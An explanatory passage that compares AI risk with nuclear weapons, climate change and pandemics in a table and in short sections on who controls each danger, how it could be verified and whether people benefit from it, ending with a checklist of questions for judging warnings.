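In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and other leading figures signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, calls the analogy with nuclear war misleadingly simple. It recommends comparing AI with nuclear winter instead, because in a nuclear winter harm spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. The table lists four other differences and also covers climate change and pandemics.

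| | Nuclear weapons | AI | Climate change | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feared harm happened? | On a small scale, in 1945 | Not on the scale people fear | Partly, and it is continuing | Yes, many times |
| Who controls the source? | A few governments | Mostly private companies | Everyone who burns fossil fuels | Usually nobody |
| Can outsiders measure it? | Roughly, by counting warheads | Computing power more easily than abilities | Yes | Mostly after an outbreak begins |
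| Do people benefit from using it? | No, apart from any protection by deterrence | Yes | Yes | No |

After Hiroshima, nobody could reasonably doubt that an atomic bomb would destroy a city, so people argued mainly about whether anyone would use one again. With AI, people still disagree about whether the worst disasters are possible, and the nuclear record cannot settle that disagreement, no matter how many years have passed without a nuclear war.

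Governments owned the warheads, so two leaders could sign a treaty and dismantle them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that in AI, private companies are competing as well as governments. Having more competitors makes an agreement harder to reach, but a government can regulate a company on its own territory, which Washington could never do to the Soviet armed forces. The two dangers also overlap, because the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to the systems that control their nuclear weapons.

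Arms control treaties could limit missiles because satellites could count the silos. AI software is easy to copy and hide, and even its makers have trouble measuring what it can do, so inspectors would probably have to monitor computer chips and data centres instead.

Supporters of a nuclear freeze did not have to give up anything they used. Limits on AI or fossil fuels would affect things people use every day, which may be one reason Americans want AI slowed but not stopped. In this respect, the politics of climate change is probably a better guide to AI than the politics of nuclear weapons.

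### Questions to ask about a warning

- What exactly would happen, how likely is it, and by when? Morgenthau's certainty has failed, but an estimate of 1 percent a year has not.
- What would count against the warning? The Doomsday Clock fails this test.
- How much of the evidence is about the danger, and how much is about the motives of the people who warn of it or dismiss it?
- Which earlier warnings is a sceptic comparing it with, and does the list leave out any that came true?
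- If an earlier danger passed, which decision reduced it?
- What might governments or companies know that the public does not, as with fallout in 1954?
- What could reduce the danger, who would have to do it, and is there any evidence that it would work?
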